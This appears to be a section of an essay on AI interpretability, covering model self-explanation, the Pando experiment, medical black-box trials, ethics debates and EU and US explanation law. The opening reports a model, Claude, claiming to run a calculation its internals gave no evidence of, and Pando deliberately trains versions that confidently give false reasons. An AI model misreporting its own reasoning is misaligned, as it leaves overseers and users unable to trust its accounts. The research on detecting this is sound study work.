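Inspecting a model's internals can reveal that its account of its own reasoning is false. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told Fortune (2025) that the company's model Claude had claimed to run a calculation when his team found no evidence of one with its tools. Such tools capture only part of what a model does, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one would be.

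Barez and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether language models have special access to their own workings. When researchers insert a concept into a model's activations, the model can sometimes report it. But models were no better at predicting their own temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at predicting other models'. In another experiment, tools that translate activations into words were no more useful than transcripts for predicting how a model would behave in altered situations.

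### The Pando experiment

It is hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful when nobody knows the true reason for an answer. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, avoided this problem by planting the reasons. They took a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, and trained 720 versions of it to answer yes or no according to secret decision trees. Each version sees ten facts, for example about a car that someone might buy, and its tree uses between one and four of them. The versions differ in what they learned to say about their answers:

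- Faithful versions give reasons taken from the true rule, such as "yes, because logging is off".
- Unfaithful versions confidently give reasons taken from a false rule about entirely different facts.
- Versions with no explanation learned only to answer yes or no.

The task was to predict a version's answers to 90 new cases from its answers to ten others. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule to explain the ten answers, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to the new cases. In some runs, GPT-5.1 also received the version's stated reasons or the output of one tool for inspecting the version's internals. The table shows the percentage of answers predicted correctly.

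| Information in addition to the ten answers | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Each figure is uncertain by about two points. Stated reasons helped most when they were faithful, and may have done slight harm when they were not. Relevance patching, which like gradients estimates how strongly each fact affects the answer, added 3.7 to 6.4 points in all three settings. An auditor usually does not know whether a model's stated reasons are faithful. If every model were either faithful or unfaithful in Pando's sense, these averages imply that stated reasons would help her more than relevance patching only if more than about 70% of models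 were faithful.

Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues checked what each tool's scores responded to. Gradients and relevance patching responded to whether a fact was part of the secret rule. The autoencoders mostly responded to the topic of the text, and their scores were no better than chance at identifying the facts in the rule. For example, a feature for logging may be active whenever a case mentions logging, whether or not the model's decision depends on it. The poor result may be partly because the team used ready-made autoencoders for Gemma that had not been trained on the versions of the model with planted rules.

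The researchers also wrote a simple program that took a vote among all the decision trees that fitted the ten answers. Without using the model's internals, it was right 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of the time in the three settings, close to relevance patching in the last. The program had the advantage of being designed for a rule that was a tree, but its success still suggests that some of the benefit of inspection came from making up for GPT-5.1's imperfect use of the examples. Inspection helped most when there were few answers to study. With only three, relevance patching added about ten points for versions whose explanations were absent or unfaithful.

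Pando's models are small and their rules are simple, with every relevant fact named in the input. A large model's reasons may involve features that nobody has named, which would make those reasons harder to find. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the method, and the best was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching.

### Whether understanding is falling behind

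Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Gao and colleagues raise the worse possibility that very capable models perform complex tasks in ways no simple description could capture. In that case, better tools would produce longer explanations without making the models understandable.

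Other evidence is more hopeful. Wider sparse models had smaller circuits and predicted better, and Steerling's concepts accounted for more of its predictions as computing power increased. Gao and colleagues think sparse models could reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They also suggest training a sparse model on one important behaviour, such as deception, and linking it to a much larger ordinary model. People would then need to understand only a small part of what the large model does.

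The two views are compatible because the best readable language model can improve every year while the most capable models pull further ahead of it. For the gap to close, readable designs would have to become more efficient faster than ordinary models become more capable. A design that needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model is far from closing it. Steerling needs much less extra computing, but it makes only the last step of the calculation readable.

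AI companies are still trying to find out how their own models work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that every leading laboratory now has a team working on this. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios that developers are "sort of growing" these systems instead of designing specific behaviours. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers this opacity a barrier to using AI in high-stakes financial or safety-critical settings, because developers cannot fully set limits on a model's behaviour and even a few mistakes could do great harm.

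## When accuracy without explanation is acceptable

When a black box makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives, refusing to use it until somebody can explain it also does harm. A hospital that rejects a more accurate cancer test will miss some cancers the test would have found. Some philosophers therefore argue that people may rely on a black box once enough testing has shown that it works. Critics reply that tests leave too much out, and that institutions owe reasons to the people they refuse or punish, however accurate the model is.

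### The argument from reliability

Medicine already accepts some treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before its mechanism was understood, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. Plausible explanations have sometimes misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved this. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed the disease more often than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

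Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base a theory of justified belief on reliability, which they call computational reliabilism. Suppose a system calculates doses of chemotherapy. If it gives trustworthy results most of the time, doctors have good reason to believe its next result, even though they cannot follow the calculation. Four kinds of evidence can show that a system is reliable:

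- comparisons of its output with known solutions and with experimental data
- checks on whether a result depends on some arbitrary simplification in the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures in building and running such systems
- the judgement of experts in the field

AlphaFold 2 has a strong record of predicting proteins' shapes, and Beisbart suggests that this record justifies believing its next prediction.

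Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can supply the missing trust. If a second program explains the first, the user needs a reason to believe the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations of unknown fidelity, but a weak one against an additive model, because the curves that a person reads are the model's own calculation. Durán and Jongsma themselves list transparency as a further sign of reliability.

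### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best direct tests of a black box in medicine. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot possible cancers.

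The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection rates in the first row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
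| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (%) | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (%) | 98.5 | 98.5 |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the fall in interval cancers was not. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups was 0.65 to 1.18, so the result narrowly met the researchers' requirement that AI not increase interval cancers by 20% or more.

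The third row of the table is the share of cancers found at screening, calculated from the first two rows as 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised this share to about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and these figures do not show how many of the extra cancers would ever have harmed the women. The share rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers that had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue, so the extra cancers are less likely to have been mostly harmless.

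These results did not depend on anyone explaining the software's scores. The trial also measured how well radiologists performed with the software, so its results included the effects of any over-reliance, which a test of the software alone would have missed.

The trial's results apply to one model, version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, used in one way. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gives the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but does no better on interval cancers. A hospital that installs the newer version is relying partly on a trial of a different model. Other ways of using AI have given different results. When AI replaced one of two radiologists in another study, detection rose by only about 4%, and in a Korean programme where one radiologist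 reads each mammogram, AI support raised it by about 14%. The review advises against averaging these studies because they addressed different questions.

### What testing leaves out

Few models get a trial like this one, and a model that does well in one place may do worse in another. Durán and Jongsma give the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. A model can also fail often in a small group with little effect on its overall accuracy. If 20 of 4,000 test patients have a rare condition and the model is wrong about half of them, those mistakes lower its accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

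Defenders of reliability can answer that these problems call for more testing. Developers could test a model for the exact decision it will inform, in the places where it will be used, and keep checking it afterward. The pneumonia model's asthma rule, for instance, correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and was dangerous only when used to decide whom to send home. But someone has to think of a test before running it, and people discovered the asthma rule because they could read it.

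A second complaint is that a person cannot contest a decision nobody explains. If a lender's model is right 95% of the time, a rejected applicant knows only that the rejection was probably correct. If the lender has her old address on file, she can correct it, but first she needs to know the address mattered. Testing can't replace an explanation here, because it measures how often errors occur without identifying the people they affect.

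Durán and Jongsma agree that a reliable result does not settle what to do. If an algorithm reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety, while others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects. An explanation of the algorithm would not settle that disagreement. Durán and Jongsma also think that doctors can take responsibility for a black box, as they do for MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain. The comparison is weaker for a system that gives a diagnosis, because an MRI scanner leaves the interpretation to the doctor. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear".

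*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge that putting interpretability before accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice". The charge is strongest when a black box would save more patients in practice, which a trial can show. It is much weaker when the black box is only a point more accurate on old records, because doctors may misread its output or refuse to use it, and either could cancel the gain.

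Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that when governments use opaque systems, citizens find it harder to scrutinise the state. Pamuk thinks counterfactual explanations and published code do not solve this, because both leave people in a problematic relationship of dependence. Pamuk wants explanations designed for public scrutiny instead. High accuracy would not meet this objection, since citizens may also dispute what the government has chosen to predict.

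In mathematics, an answer can be certainly correct and still not provide the understanding people wanted. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A patient who wants a correct diagnosis may not care how the software reached it, but for a mathematician, a proof that nobody understands has achieved only part of its purpose.

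### The double-standard argument

People make many important decisions without being able to say accurately how they reached them. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of black boxes overlook this. A loan officer may prefer a well-dressed applicant largely because of a first impression, and later give a sincere but false reason. Zerilli and colleagues consider it a double standard that a committee of the UK's House of Lords wanted to rule out any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant using less accurate systems.

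Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think the explanation should resemble the reasons people give one another. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people usually explain behaviour by citing beliefs and goals. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, nobody needs an account of her neurons to understand why. Zerilli and colleagues think an applicant likewise needs the main reasons for a decision, and that a network's weights would not help.

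In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants for the sake of argument that black boxes are as transparent as people, but denies that this is enough. Human thinking evolved slowly and in similar environments, so its opacity is stable and much the same from person to person. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so their hidden processes may produce errors that no person would make, including new forms of discrimination. Plausible reasons given afterward could make those errors harder to notice.

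A faulty model may affect every loan applicant in a country, while a prejudiced loan officer affects one branch. This is a good reason to examine machines more closely than people, but it supports more testing as much as more explanation. Testing is also easier with a machine. An auditor can run a lender's model on 10,000 applications, change only the applicant's sex, and count how many decisions change, whereas a loan officer would soon notice the repetition.

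The comparison with people also doesn't excuse low-fidelity explanations. People often put up with a loan officer's mistaken account of her own motives because they can't check it, but a lender can check an explanation against its model. In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli asks for explanations that track the system's behaviour, and accepts that some situations require deeper ones. After a self-driving car crashes, for example, "it judged that the road was clear" may be true but would not help an engineer find the fault.

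### What the public prefers

In February 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) ran two citizens' juries for *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days questioning experts and discussing the issue. The jurors considered AI that diagnoses strokes, matches donated kidneys to patients, selects job applicants, or decides which offenders may join a rehabilitation scheme instead of facing prosecution. For each use, they voted on three hypothetical systems. The table shows the number of votes.

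| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

Jurors who favoured accuracy in medicine talked about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know "which order the balls come up". In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations so that people could improve their prospects and others could notice bias. They also doubted that there was always one best person for a job, so accuracy mattered less to them.

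The difference between medicine and the other uses may be partly due to the witnesses. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke survivors. In the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from anyone the systems would be used to judge.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 people for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. When accuracy was not at stake, people rated explainability as important. Across many uses of AI, their ratings averaged 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5 in a representative American sample and 3.68 in a British one. Ratings were higher when decisions had serious consequences or allocated something scarce, such as vaccines.

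In two of the studies, participants had to choose by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average they preferred accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. However, the reported statistics imply that the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so the preference was weak. The researchers also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

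Both teams told people to assume a trade-off, and one end of Nussberger's slider was an AI with no accuracy, which nobody would use. On tabular data, the choice is often between a readable model and a black box that is one or two percentage points more accurate. Neither team asked about a gap that small, so these results are poor evidence that the public would want a lender to choose the black box.

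### What the law requires

European lawyers disagreed for years about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation. Article 22 restricts significant decisions that computers make without human involvement. A recital mentions a right to an explanation of such decisions, but recitals are not binding, and van der Veer and colleagues note that lawmakers had removed the right from the binding articles. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in CK's case that people have this right under Article 15, which entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court reasoned that people need an explanation to challenge a decision effectively.

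Under the ruling, a firm may use a black box if it can explain, in terms an ordinary person can understand, how it used someone's data. The explanation must describe the procedure the firm actually applied, so a clear explanation that does not closely match that procedure would not be enough.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. People have this right when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give a usable explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the model itself need not be readable. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes with a computer's help. It does not cover mammography software, which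 the Act regulates as a medical device.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. But the article depends on the Act's category of high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for such systems, including credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders that refuse credit to state the specific principal reasons in an adverse-action notice. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. A lender can meet this duty with a black box, but it must then find out which inputs mattered most, and SHAP and LIME may give different answers. With an additive model, the lender could read each input's contribution from the curves. It would still have to choose whom to compare the applicant with, because an income that counts against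 her when compared with the average borrower may count in her favour when compared with the average refused applicant.
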